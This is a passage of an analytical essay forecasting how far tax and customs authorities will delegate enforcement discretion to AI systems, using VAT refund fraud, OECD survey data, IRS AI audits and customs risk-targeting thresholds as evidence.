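# Forecasting how quickly states will delegate enforcement discretion to AI systems

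## What enforcement discretion is and how it passes to a system

Enforcement discretion is the leeway an official has to decide whether to apply a coercive rule, against whom, and how strictly. A coercive rule is one the state backs with fines, seizure, detention or other force. A police officer uses this discretion when letting a speeding driver off with a warning, as does a tax inspector who audits one restaurant but not its neighbour, or a customs officer who lets a container through without inspecting it. Computers have made some of these choices for decades, and governments are now handing more of them to artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and can increasingly read documents, reason about them and act. Trying to forecast how fast officials' discretion will pass to such systems, and where the transfer will stop, requires first defining exactly what is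 being transferred.

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis gave the classic definition of discretion in 1969. An official has it where the limits of the office leave room to choose "among possible courses of action and inaction" (quoted in Goldsmith and Yang, 2025, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). Inaction matters a great deal in enforcement. When an inspector passes over a firm, nobody has to write down a reason, the firm rarely learns how close it came to being chosen, and there is nothing to appeal. Passing over firms is most of what a tax authority does. It would need far more staff to check every return in full, as *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) points out, so somebody must choose which returns to check.

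Scholars disagree about what this freedom is. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) writes that lawyers tend to see it as authority that a rule grants, while sociologists see it as a trained capacity to judge situations. The difference matters for a forecast because a legislature can move discretion to a machine by redrafting the rules if discretion is only what the rules grant, but if it is a capacity to judge, the machine must have that capacity too.

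### One refund claim, six decisions

Value-added tax (VAT) shows where enforcement choices arise. A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to the state. An exporter charges no VAT on sales abroad, so the state owes it a refund for the VAT it paid on purchases. These refunds attract fraud because the sums are large. Refunds sometimes exceed half of gross VAT collections, according to *How to Manage Value-Added Tax Refunds*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) guide (Pessoa, Okello and colleagues, 2021).

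Suppose a small, newly registered company buys mobile phones from a domestic wholesaler for €1 million plus €200,000 of VAT, ships them abroad and claims the VAT back. The claim may be honest, or it may be the last step in a carousel fraud, in which an earlier seller in the chain collected VAT and vanished without paying it to the treasury, so that the treasury would refund money it never received.

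The tax authority first decides whether to *select a case* or let it go. In the procedure that Pessoa and colleagues recommend, software screens each claim on arrival with risk models and compares it with electronic invoices and data from third parties. The authority pays low-risk claims and holds the rest for checking. Officials set the risk threshold, which applies to every claimant, and then choose which of the held claims to open first.

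*Investigating* can mean a short desk review, an audit of a single issue or a full audit. The investigator also decides whether to ask a foreign tax authority about the buyer and whether anyone should open the shipping container. *How to Combat Value-Added Tax Refund Fraud* (Andrew and Baer 2023) describes containers of supposed machine tools that held scrap metal of the same weight. The company goes without its €200,000 while the investigator does this work, and such delays can help to put an honest company out of business. In effect, the investigator imposes a burden before anyone has established a breach.

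Suppose the audit finds that a seller three transactions back has vanished. *Finding a breach* requires more than that, because the exporter may have been an innocent customer. Under a European court ruling known as Kittel, the British tax authority could refuse a refund if it could show that the trader knew, or had the means of knowing, that its deals were part of a fraud. Two careful officials can read the same file and disagree about whether a price 8% below the market was a warning sign or a bargain.

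An official who concludes that the company knew must then *choose the sanction*. Refusing the refund may be enough. The British strategy that Andrew and Baer describe also allowed officials to demand a financial security before the trader supplied more goods, or to hold a business liable for VAT that someone else in the chain had stolen. Prosecutors pursued the "guiding minds" and only some of the other participants, so someone had to choose which ones.

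If the money has already been paid out, the state moves on to *collecting or using force*. Officials can deduct the debt from the company's next refund, agree to instalments, seize property or write the debt off as not worth pursuing. British investigators recovered assets as far away as Dubai. The last stage is *hearing the appeal*, where a reviewer or a judge decides how far to believe each side and whether the sanction was out of proportion. Officials have less leeway at this stage, but what the company ought to have known is as open a question for the judge as it was for the auditor.

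### Four levels of delegation

A system can take over any of these six decisions partly or fully. Engineers who study automation grade it on scales with as many as ten steps. This forecast simplifies those scales to the four delegation levels below, which differ in ways an outsider might be able to observe. The right-hand column applies each level to one decision, whether to refuse the phone exporter's refund.

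| Level | What the system does | The refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flags or ranks cases | The system marks the claim as high-risk. An official opens the file and decides everything after that. |
| 2 | Proposes an outcome that an official confirms | The system drafts a refusal with reasons. An official signs it, changes it or throws it away. |
| 3 | Decides unless an official steps in | The refusal takes effect after, say, ten days unless an official stops it. |
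| 4 | Decides and acts, with people involved only on appeal | The system refuses the claim and notifies the company. A person reads the file only if the company appeals. |

A decision at level 3 or 4 is a *fully automated decision*, meaning it takes effect without prior human review. The law in many places restricts such decisions. The line between levels 2 and 3 is less clear in practice than in the table, because an official who signs every draft without reading it adds little to the decision.

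A level describes one decision about one set of cases, not a whole agency or piece of software. The screening program, for example, works at level 1 for the phone exporter, whose claim it flags. When it scores a claim as low-risk, the claim is paid without any official looking at it. The program has then decided not to enforce against that claimant, which is Davis's "inaction" at level 4. The number of cases no official sees can be large. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decides some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch authorities receive each year, or roughly 9.9 million, while built-in fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for officials.

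### The speed camera test

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch speeding fines worked before and after 1990. Under the old system, a police officer stopped the car, assessed the driver and gave either a warning or a ticket. If the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the circumstances and could lower the fine or drop the case, which could otherwise go to a judge. From 1990, a camera photographed the number plate, clerks entered the data, and a central agency's computers issued the fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was the same whatever the reason. The new law also ended prosecutors' power to reduce a fine because a road sign had been missing.

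The camera fine is clearly level 4 on the scale above, since no official considered the case until the driver appealed. But the software took over no discretion, because the legislature had already removed it by fixing the fine and declaring circumstances irrelevant. This is *rule automation*, meaning software applies a fixed legal rule that leaves nothing to judge. One test for discretion is whether two competent officials with the same facts could properly reach different outcomes. They couldn't with a camera fine, but they could when deciding whether the phone exporter should have suspected fraud. A model that makes that decision has taken over discretion in the full sense.

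The Dutch tax figure mostly reflects automation like the camera's. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the programs behind it put data into formulas, and they cite a description of a similar Norwegian system as something nobody would call artificial intelligence. A forecaster who counted the figure as AI delegation would conclude that the change was largely over before modern AI arrived. The fraud-risk rules are harder to classify. Officials wrote them, so people still judged what looks suspicious, though they did so in advance. By 2020 there were plans to replace the rules with data analysis. When a model infers from past cases what a suspicious return looks like, no official has made that judgement even in advance, although officials still choose the data and the cut-off.

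### Where the discretion goes

Most thinking on this subject starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which is about police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens in person. They have too many cases, and the rules fit some of them badly, so they work out routines for whom to believe and what to let go. Lipsky argued that for the citizen, those routines are the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Lipsky also expected this discretion to last, writing of social welfare programmes that "there remains an irreducible extent to which worker discretion cannot be eradicated" (quoted in Hupe).

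Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had eradicated much of this discretion. Their other case, Dutch student grants, involves handing out money rather than coercion, but it shows how decisions passed to a computer in stages. Officials once judged each student individually, and a department head who saw an applicant arrive by car took it as proof that the applicant could pay for college. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, which is level 2. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone and a person looked only if the student objected, which is level 4. Bovens and Zouridis describe agencies moving from street-level to *screen-level* bureaucracy, where staff handle cases through a computer that does most of the assessing, and then to *system-level* bureaucracy, where software runs nearly the whole process. Human involvement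 in individual cases drops from full to partial to none. These labels fit the four levels only loosely because they describe whole organisations. Bovens and Zouridis still call the grants agency of 1986 screen-level, although its decisions were at level 4.

Their more lasting claim is that the people who build the systems gain discretion, because someone has to decide what a vague legal term means in code, and that choice then applies to everybody. When designers translated the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into software, they chose one reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. In the refund case, the equivalent person is whoever sets the risk threshold. Zouridis and colleagues say data analysts have gained leeway too, and they expect discretion in individual administrative decisions to disappear in the longer run, at an uneven pace.

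I would not lean on that prediction too heavily.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they expected automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then form. A statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh leaves little to program. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in automated Dutch agencies kept room for interpretation that the systems concealed. If such hidden discretion is common, official records will overstate how much discretion has passed to the systems.

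AI, however, which Zouridis and colleagues left out of their analysis, weakens the limit that the earlier paper relied on. A current language model can read the exporter's emails, price lists and invoices and write a reasoned opinion on whether the company should have known, without a programmer first turning "should have known" into code. Vague law alone therefore no longer prevents the use of software, though the model's opinion may not be good enough to act on.

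### Control of the new agent

In economics, principal-agent theory covers cases where a principal gives a task to an agent it cannot fully observe, and the agent may not do what the principal wants. An AI system can be such an agent without being lazy or corrupt, since biased data or a badly specified goal is enough to make it depart from the principal's wishes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory to states and AI. They identify three difficulties, which the refund claim illustrates. An auditor may be unable to tell why the system scored the exporter as it did (assessability). After some years of automated refusals, the authority may have few people left who can trace a chain of invoices, so it cannot easily take the job back (dependency). The company may also have no practical way to challenge its score (contestability).

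The three authors expect "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use and the loss of control becomes apparent later. They tested public reactions in a UK survey experiment, using short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions highlighted the three difficulties. Because respondents were reacting to a paragraph of text, this is weak evidence about what citizens would do after a real refusal, and weaker still about what governments would do in response. The dependency argument matters more directly for a forecast. If it holds, delegation is easier to extend than to undo, so a model of its spread should not treat increases and decreases as equally likely.

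One difficulty with this view is that human auditors were imperfectly supervised too. Legislatures and courts have always had to control officials who know more than they do. Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which addresses a related question, that courts do this partly through procedure, since a judge who cannot tell whether an agency was right can still check that it gave its real reasons and considered the evidence. A tax authority could demand the same of a system that refuses refunds, although a written reason is useful only if it reflects how the system reached its result.

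Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can increase discretion and accountability together. People usually assume a trade-off, because the more freely officials decide, the harder it is to audit them by a common standard. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI eases this trade-off by taking over routine work, which frees officials for difficult cases, and by creating a record that managers can inspect. In Valencia, Spain, a system called SALER warns of irregularities in public procurement, and civil servants remain free to disregard its alerts. In Brazil, environmental police moved from patrols to work guided by satellite positioning and data, which let commanders see decisions in the field that they previously could not see.

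These are real cases, but the claim that both quantities rise is conceptual, and the paper illustrates it with a diagram rather than measuring it. The paper's survey of the field also includes Swiss employment offices where scores nudged caseworkers towards easier clients. More importantly, SALER and, in substance, much of what the paper describes work at level 1, while Bovens and Zouridis built their theory on mass decisions at level 4. The two camps are often describing different decisions, and their real dispute is whether delegation will stop at levels 1 and 2 or continue to higher levels.

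AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, make that dispute more pressing. Members of a working group of government officials wrote in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) that government AI is moving from supporting decisions to acting, while a person sets the goal and boundaries. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the members gave their own views.) An agent with the exporter's file could request documents, compare prices, conclude that the company knew and draft the refusal. An official who then signed the refusal would have confirmed that decision after delegating, perhaps without noticing, two or three earlier ones.

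### What a forecast has to name

A hypothetical tax authority receives 100,000 refund claims a year. Software pays 85,000 of them without human review and sends 15,000 to auditors, who refuse 3,000. This state has delegated 85% of claims at level 4 at the selection stage and none at the refusal stage. The following year, the software refuses 300 of the 3,000 by itself because their invoices carry tax numbers of sellers that do not exist. A tenth of refusals are now fully automated, but all of these are rule automation, so the share of *judgement* that has passed to a system is still zero.

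The claim that "states delegate enforcement to AI" can therefore be true, false or half true of the same tax office, depending on the decision point, the delegation level and the share of cases it refers to. Without a date, it also can't be proved wrong. A testable forecast would be, for example, that by the end of 2030 at least five national tax administrations will make at least a tenth of their refusals of VAT refunds for suspected fraud at delegation level 3 or 4, in cases that call for judgement. If the forecast covered payments of low-risk claims instead of refusals, and dropped the condition about judgement, it would probably have come true already.

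## What a decade of tax administration data shows

Testing a forecast in that form would require counts of decisions by stage and delegation level. The closest substitute comes from two surveys of tax administrations with simpler questions. The Asian Development Bank, the IMF, the OECD and two associations of tax authorities, CIAT (mainly for the Americas) and IOTA (for Europe), jointly run the International Survey on Revenue Administration (ISORA). The OECD-led Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives (ITTI) records which digital tools an administration has and what it uses them for. Both rely on self-reported answers that nobody validates.

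The OECD draws on both for a regular comparison of tax systems. The thirteenth edition, *Tax Administration 2025*, covers 58 advanced and emerging economies. According to the tax news service RegFollower, it came out on 17 November 2025 with ISORA answers for fiscal year 2023 and ITTI answers for 2024. The ISORA figures were therefore about two years old on publication and about three years old by December 2026. A 2026 edition on the same timetable would add fiscal year 2024, which is still well before the newest government experiments with AI agents.

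Self-reporting could distort the answers in both directions. A tax commissioner who wants to look modern has a reason to report using AI after a single small trial, which would inflate the adoption rate (the share of administrations that report using a technology at all). The same commissioner may prefer to say little about software that picks out fraud suspects, which would hide the uses that matter most for enforcement.

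### From five administrations to forty

For each technology, ISORA records whether an administration uses it, is implementing it for future use, or does neither. The OECD publishes the results for AI, including machine learning, as percentages. The counts in brackets are the whole numbers that produce those percentages.

| Status of AI | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 8.6% (5 of 58) | 29.8% (17 of 57) | 69.0% (40 of 58) |
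| Being implemented | 13.8% (8) | 15.8% (9) | 24.1% (14) |
| Not in use | 77.6% (45) | 54.4% (31) | 6.9% (4) |

The three columns may not cover the same countries. The number of respondents shifts by one, and the 2016 figures come from the OECD's 2019 edition, which had its own list of members. This hardly affects the trend, since each administration accounts for only 1.7 percentage points and no plausible change in membership could raise the number of users from five to forty. The OECD series' limited coverage is a bigger concern, because a forecast about states in general covers more than three times as many countries, and many of those the series leaves out are poorer.

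The rise in AI use looks steadier in counts of administrations than in percentages. Twelve more administrations used AI in 2018 than in 2016, or six a year, and 23 more used it in 2023 than in 2018, a little under five a year. If the 14 administrations that were implementing AI in 2023 all finished, 54 of the 58 would be using it, and the adoption rate would have little room to rise, however much enforcement discretion they gave to AI.

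Only nine administrations were implementing AI in 2018, so if the membership stayed roughly the same, at least 14 of the 23 new users in 2023 had gone from not having started to using AI within five years. Adoption of other technologies levelled off at different points. By 2023, 96.6% of administrations used data science tools, and the rest were preparing to. Use of robotic process automation, in which software imitates a clerk's routine keystrokes, rose from 22.8% to 60.3% over the same five years, but 36.2% of administrations still reported no use of it and almost none were preparing to use it.

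The adoption rate does not show what tax administrations use AI for. Virtual assistants such as chatbots spread almost exactly as AI did, from 34.5% of administrations in 2018 to 70.7% in 2023, and the OECD notes that AI powers some of them. A tax office whose only AI answers questions about filing deadlines counts the same as one that scores every return for fraud. The phrase "including machine learning" also allows an office to count statistical models that it might have called something else in 2016, so part of the early rise may be relabelling.

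Audit results offer a rough check on how much tax administrations use AI to choose cases. If models selected a large share of audits, and did so better than officials had, auditors should find errors more often. The OECD reports that in the 40 jurisdictions with complete data, 57.4% of audits led to an adjustment in 2018 and 59.8% in 2023. This increase was small, although the share of administrations using AI more than doubled in that time.

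One innocent explanation is that automatic checks may have caught the easy errors first and left auditors with harder cases. The extra tax from audits fell from 4.0% to 3.0% of collections, which fits that explanation, but the OECD also suggests that taxpayers may be complying better because they know how much data the authorities hold. The evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it gives some reason to doubt that a "yes" in the AI column meant a large change in who got audited.

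### The missing denominator

Unlike ISORA, ITTI covers what AI is used for. For 2024, the OECD reports figures of 74.4% for detecting tax evasion and fraud and 64.1% for risk assessment. The table's heading, "Percentage of administrations", could suggest that about three-quarters of tax authorities use AI to detect fraud.

The arithmetic rules that reading out. Most of the ITTI results fit a group of 54 administrations. For instance, 98.1% control which users can see their data, which matches 53 of 54. But no whole number out of 54 gives the 74.4% for fraud, since 40 gives 74.1% and 41 gives 75.9%. Among groups of up to 58 administrations, only a group of 39 can produce the 64.1% for risk assessment, with 25 answering yes. The fraud figure also fits that group, as 29 of 39.

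Those 39 are almost certainly the administrations that use AI. For big data, the same table shows that 47 of the 54 administrations use it, and it labels the figures for each purpose "if yes" because they are shares of the 47. The AI columns lack that label, but 39 of 54 is 72.2%, a plausible increase from the 69.0% that ISORA recorded a year earlier. The other 15 may instead have left the questions blank, in which case the true shares could be somewhat higher.

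Of all 54 administrations, about 54% used AI to detect fraud and about 46% used it in risk assessment. The OECD says that a majority already did both. This is narrowly true for fraud detection, but not for risk assessment unless some of the 15 used AI without reporting it.

Two other uses in ITTI, AI that assists officials in deciding and AI that recommends actions, come closer to a decision. The published shares are 43.6% and 41.0%, which again fit a base of 39 administrations, with 17 and 16 reporting each use. Out of all 54 administrations, each share is about three in ten. A recommendation that an official must accept or reject is level 2 on the scale in the previous section, but "assisting" could mean anything from fetching a precedent to drafting the refusal.

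*Tax Administration 2025* has no column for administrations that let AI take the final decision in its table on the analytical uses of AI. Some may still do so, but the international series stops at level 2, just before the fully automated decisions that a forecast of delegation most needs to count.

### What software already decides

Tax offices make many fully automated decisions, but the surveys list them under another heading. ITTI records which online services give taxpayers an automated response, without human intervention, when their case meets pre-determined criteria. For personal income tax, the OECD reports that 76.9% of administrations (40 of 52) process returns automatically and send out the assessment, the official statement of what a taxpayer owes. The share is 74.0% for VAT returns and 64.8% for company tax returns.

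Two other services are closer to coercion. Of the administrations, 48.1% automatically accept or reject requests to pay income tax in instalments, and 26.9% do so for requests to extend a deadline. An official who agrees to instalments is using discretion at the collection stage, as in the phone exporter's case. Suppose the criteria for automatic approval are a debt under €5,000, repayment within twelve months and no missed payments. Software then decides at level 4, but this is rule automation because a person chose the €5,000 threshold beforehand.

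The answers do not show whether computers refuse requests or only grant them. An office that grants every small request by computer and passes the rest to staff would answer yes, as would one that also refuses requests by computer, though only the second has delegated the power to refuse. The surveys also do not measure volume, so an office that automates a hundred replies counts the same as the Dutch authorities with their millions of returns.

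Part of the gap between the two services arises because fewer administrations let taxpayers request deadline extensions online (65.4%) than instalments (75.0%). Among those that have the online form, about 41% automate decisions on extensions and about 64% on instalments. A forecaster who saw only the headline 26.9% for extensions might blame legal doubts for a shortfall that is partly due to missing online forms.

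ISORA also covers a third kind of automation, the electronic compliance check, which compares a return with other data or tests it against set rules. In 2023, 91.4% of administrations used these checks. Of these, 64.2% ran them while the taxpayer was filling in the form, 64.2% at submission, and 86.8% afterwards.

The effect of a check on a taxpayer depends heavily on when it happens. If someone omits €900 of bank interest that the bank has already reported, a prompt during filing lets them choose whether to correct the return, which they can do at no cost. A check after submission may lead to a letter, and the OECD also mentions automatic denial of a claim. A denial is a level 4 decision against the taxpayer, yet the survey puts it in the same column as the prompt. So at most 91.4% of administrations deny claims automatically, and the real share could be far lower.

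The figures fit the delegation levels as follows.

| Reported use | Share of administrations | Level | Judgement or fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to detect fraud, 2024 | about 54% (of 54) | 1 | Judgement about whom to check |
| AI in risk assessment, 2024 | about 46% (of 54) | 1 for flagged cases, possibly 4 for those passed over | Judgement about whom to check |
| AI that assists decisions or recommends actions, 2024 | about 30% each (of 54) | 1 or 2 | Judgement, shared with an official |
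| Electronic checks on returns, 2023 | 91.4% (of 58) | 1 for prompts and flags, 4 for automatic denials | Mostly fixed rule |
| Income tax returns assessed automatically, 2024 | 76.9% (of 52) | 4 | Fixed rule |
| Instalment requests answered automatically, 2024 | 48.1% (of 52) | 4 | Fixed rule |
| Deadline extensions answered automatically, 2024 | 26.9% (of 52) | 4 | Fixed rule |
| AI taking final decisions | No column in the OECD's table | 3 or 4 | Would be judgement |

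AI appears at the bottom of the scale and conventional automation at the top. This doesn't show that judgement stays with officials, because the two can combine in a way that neither question detects. A "pre-determined criterion" can be based on a score that a model produces. An office might automatically grant instalments to anyone whose risk score is below 30 and refuse everyone above 70. The thresholds are fixed rules, but the score is a judgement about the person, and the decision takes effect without review. That office would truthfully report using AI in risk assessment and automating responses to instalment requests, and an office that kept the two separate would give the same answers.

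Latvia's tax authority rates companies on their compliance and publishes the overall ratings. Each company can also see the indicators behind its own rating. Highly rated companies get cooperation benefits, while those with low ratings face restrictions. The OECD describes criteria and a calculation algorithm, not AI, so this is not an example of a model exercising discretion. However, an administration could later add a model to this kind of scheme without changing anything taxpayers would notice.

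### What the national tools do

The examples that administrations give the OECD offer some sense of what a "yes" answer means in practice. They are somewhat promotional, since governments rarely volunteer failed projects, and few include a measured result.

France and Greece match aerial images to property declarations. Software finds a structure in a photograph, such as a swimming pool, and flags a suspected breach if the structure is missing from the owner's tax file. The system is at level 1 if an official checks the photograph before a bill goes out, and at level 4 if the bill goes out automatically. Either way, little discretion remains once the pool is confirmed, because the law determines the tax. The discretion lies earlier, in choosing which regions to search and which kinds of structure to look for. Before such software, an inspector might have driven past the same house for years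 and chosen not to act.

China launched a similar system in 2024. According to the OECD, it maps taxpayers' registered addresses together with housing and land records, uses AI to identify taxable land in remote images, and compares the results to detect possible evasion. The OECD describes it as a tool for officials, so it too appears to work at level 1.

Since 2024, Italy's revenue agency has been developing a model that groups taxpayers by their risk of evading VAT. A separate tool, TaxnetVA, draws firms as points and their transactions or shareholdings as lines between them, so that an auditor can see suspicious chains of trade, such as those used in carousel fraud. In the refund case of the previous section, this graph could help the auditor quickly find the seller that vanished three transactions back, but it wouldn't show whether the exporter should have known about that seller.

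Austria also uses predictive analytics to rank returns and claims for officials to examine. Australia runs machine learning models on a private cloud to identify possible non-compliance, particularly fraud, where behaviour changes quickly. Thailand uses language software to sort descriptions of income and invoices, which helps it find businesses that never registered for tax. The OECD says the Thai software improved the accuracy of income classification by 60%, but gives no starting level, so the remaining error rate is unclear.

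Japan also uses AI at a later stage of enforcement, collection. Its tax agency built one model that predicts whether a phone call, a visit or a letter will work best for each taxpayer who has not complied, and another that predicts the day and hour when the person will answer the phone. Between July 2023 and June 2024, the response rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than without AI, one of the few measured results among these examples. Few people would consider the timing of a call coercive, but a model that suggests which taxpayers get a visit instead of a letter has some influence over how hard the state presses them.

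Brazil has introduced AI at the last stage, the tax appeal. Appeals are a plausible place for it because thousands of taxpayers may raise the same legal point. Software that groups those appeals for one official to handle together works at level 1. Software that drafts the ruling works at level 2. This would matter more at appeal than at earlier stages because, if a system also made the first decision, the scale relies on the appeal for a person to look at the case.

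None of these examples describes a model that refuses a claim or imposes a penalty in a case that calls for judgement. This is only moderate evidence that such models are rare, because tax administrations wrote the examples, and an administration proud of catching tax evaders might well be reluctant to publicise that a machine had decided their cases.

### One agency up close

Outside auditors publish reports on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, which allows a closer look at its use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from the ten the agency had reported in August 2022. Some of that growth may come from better record-keeping, and a single "use" can be anything from a chatbot to a fraud model.

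Of the 126 AI uses the IRS listed, 65 did not appear in the public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research and development. GAO also found that the inventory left out contractor tools meant to help the IRS build criminal cases. Anyone relying on public records would have missed more than half of the IRS's uses, including some of the more coercive ones. If other tax authorities keep their lists in the same way, surveys will understate delegation where it matters most, in coercive enforcement.

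In November 2026 Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services in the IRS's Taxpayer Service Division, described a further step (FedScoop, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, 2026). Machine learning models already look for anomalies in tax returns. The IRS sorts the returns they flag into groups and compares them with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high.

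The new tool, an AI agent, would start after that point. When the IRS suspects a thief has filed a return in someone's name, it writes to the taxpayer, who may send back pages of documents. Clifford wants the agent to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand the file to an employee to decide. Clifford said a person would always make the judgements. Clifford gave no date for deployment and expected the IRS to extend the tool to other areas once tests showed that it worked.

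Clifford called this work clerical, and there is a good argument for that view. Junior staff have long sorted letters and written summaries for the person who signs. When software does the same work faster, that person still signs, and the speed can help an honest taxpayer whose refund is stuck in a queue.

The opposing argument is that an AI agent's summary settles much of a case before anyone signs off. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives a hypothetical example. A taxpayer whose return is on hold writes back that she has changed address and sends her lease, a household bill and a letter from her employer as proof. The agent's summary amounts to "address documents provided". An employee with a long queue reads this and keeps the hold in place. The taxpayer can't tell whether her employer's letter ever reached the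 person who decided.

Thornhill's example is invented, and nobody has shown that the IRS tool makes such omissions. But it shows that the disagreement depends on whether the employee receives the original pages and has time to read them. FedScoop's account does not settle this.

For the final decision on whether the return is fraudulent, the pilot is at level 1 if the agent only gathers evidence, or level 2 if the case it builds points towards an outcome. But if the employee sees only the summary, the agent also decides which pages matter, whether the reply answers the question and when the file is complete, and those decisions are at level 4. The case would still appear in official counts as a human decision.

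Six weeks before Clifford spoke, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, had published an audit of the agency's AI risk management. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the inspectors looked at how the IRS had tested the data behind five of its uses of AI. One had documented testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) adds that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

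The IRS may have run tests that it did not document. Its managers told the inspectors that they had checked the data and judged whether it suited each purpose, but had not made it a priority to record or standardise the checks. Five cases are also a small sample from an inventory of more than a hundred. The finding is still relevant to forecasting because it suggests that unfinished paperwork did not stop the IRS from using AI. A forecaster who expected agencies to document that their systems work before delegating to them would have predicted a slower rollout.

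Spain's tax agency describes a stricter arrangement. According to the OECD, it has a set method for AI projects that covers data sources, bias and periodic retraining. Its IT, business, security and legal departments can all take part, and a project cannot proceed unless every party approves it. If the agency applies the method as described, it could slow delegation without affecting the adoption rate, since Spain would count as an AI user either way. However, the evidence for this is Spain's own account, whereas the IRS findings come from an outside inspector with access to the files.

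The IRS agreed with the inspector general's recommendations and committed to completing impact assessments, as of November 2026, for the "high-impact" AI it had already deployed. US federal rules use that term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This commitment covers deployed systems, whereas the fraud agent is a pilot. Under a separate provision of the IRS policy on AI, a senior official can certify that a high-impact pilot may go ahead without one or more of the minimum risk management practices. Whether the fraud agent counts as high-impact may depend on how the agency classifies building a case.

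## How customs services adopted risk targeting

Tax surveys combine many kinds of decisions, which makes it hard to tell how far any one of them has passed to software. Customs is simpler because every customs service must choose which arriving goods to search, and none can search everything. China's customs service handles over 600 million declarations a year, or about 19 every second, according to figures it gave a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee in December 2025 (WTO 2026). Customs services handed much of the choice of what to search to software well before they had machine learning. Their record gives some idea of how fast tools for directing searches spread, and of how far to trust governments' reports that they have them.

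### How a declaration leads to a search

An importer files a declaration that gives the goods' type, origin, weight and price. The customs service then assigns it to one of several channels, which most services name by colour. Customs officials call this sorting *selectivity*. Goods on the green channel leave as soon as the importer has paid the duty. On the yellow channel, an officer checks the documents, for example by comparing the invoice with the declared price. On the red channel, officers open the container. Some services add a blue channel, on which the goods leave at once and auditors check the importer's books later.

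When software picks the channel, the delegation level depends on the result. Clearing a declaration through the green channel without any official seeing it is a level 4 decision not to enforce, as with the low-risk refund claims in the VAT example. A red result is harder to classify. As a judgment about fraud, it is level 1, because the software has only flagged a suspicion. But if officers must search whatever is marked red, the software has also decided on the search, which burdens the importer even when officers find nothing, since goods may sit in port for days and fruit may rot.

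Suppose an importer declares 10,000 pairs of shoes at €4 a pair, when similar shoes usually cost €9. At a duty of 17%, the false price would save the importer €8,500.

In a customs service without software, an officer reads the papers and decides whether to inspect the container. A good officer may notice an odd price or remember the importer from last year. But an officer can also take a bribe to let the container through, which is one reason reformers wanted computers to choose which containers to inspect.

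*Weighted rules* came next. Staff at headquarters list warning signs and assign points to each. The shoes might get 35 points for a price more than 30% below the usual one, 20 because the importer is new, and 15 because of the port they left from. That makes 70, and anything above 60 turns red. No law fixes the points, so this isn't rule automation. As with the Dutch fraud-risk rules, officials have judged in advance what looks suspicious. The weakness is that importers learn to avoid points. One who declares €6.50 a pair stays within 30% of the usual price, avoids the 35 points and gets a green light.

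A *trained model* replaces the points with patterns found in thousands of old declarations and the results of past searches. It uses them to estimate how likely a new declaration is to be fraudulent. It might find that shoes at €6.50 are suspicious only if they also weigh too little and the customs agent started work last month, even though nobody wrote a rule for that combination. As with the tax models, officials choose only the training data and the cut-off. A service can use all three methods together, with fixed rules for banned goods and officers free to add their own searches.

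### Who sets the threshold

A hypothetical port receives 10,000 declarations a week, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model scores each declaration from 0 to 100, and officers search every shipment that scores above a threshold. Fraud is typically most concentrated among the highest scores.

| Threshold | Searches a week | Frauds found | Frauds missed | Searches for each extra fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
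| 80 | 300 | 120 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 160 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 190 | 10 | about 67 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds 700 searches and catches 40 more frauds. Lowering it again to 40 adds another 2,000 searches and catches only 30 more. The best threshold depends on how much a search and a missed fraud cost. If a search costs €150 in officers' time and importers' delays, 60 is the cheapest of the three when the average missed fraud costs between about €2,600 and €10,000. Below that range 80 is cheapest, and above it 40 is.

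No model can determine how much an honest importer's lost day should count against the treasury's lost duty, so somebody has to decide, and no sensible monetary value can be put on a missed weapon. The decision usually falls to a risk unit at headquarters, but the staffing budget often settles the threshold first. A port with enough officers for 1,000 searches a week will end up with a threshold near 60 whatever the risk unit thinks, so whoever cut the number of officers has in effect set it.

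International law gives governments wide discretion over customs risk targeting. Article 7.4 of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, a treaty meant to speed goods across borders, requires members, as far as possible, to concentrate controls on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. Members must select consignments using suitable criteria, such as product code, country of origin, value and the trader's record, and must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The article does not limit the share of goods a customs service may search or specify who or what should apply the criteria.

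### Why some searches should be random

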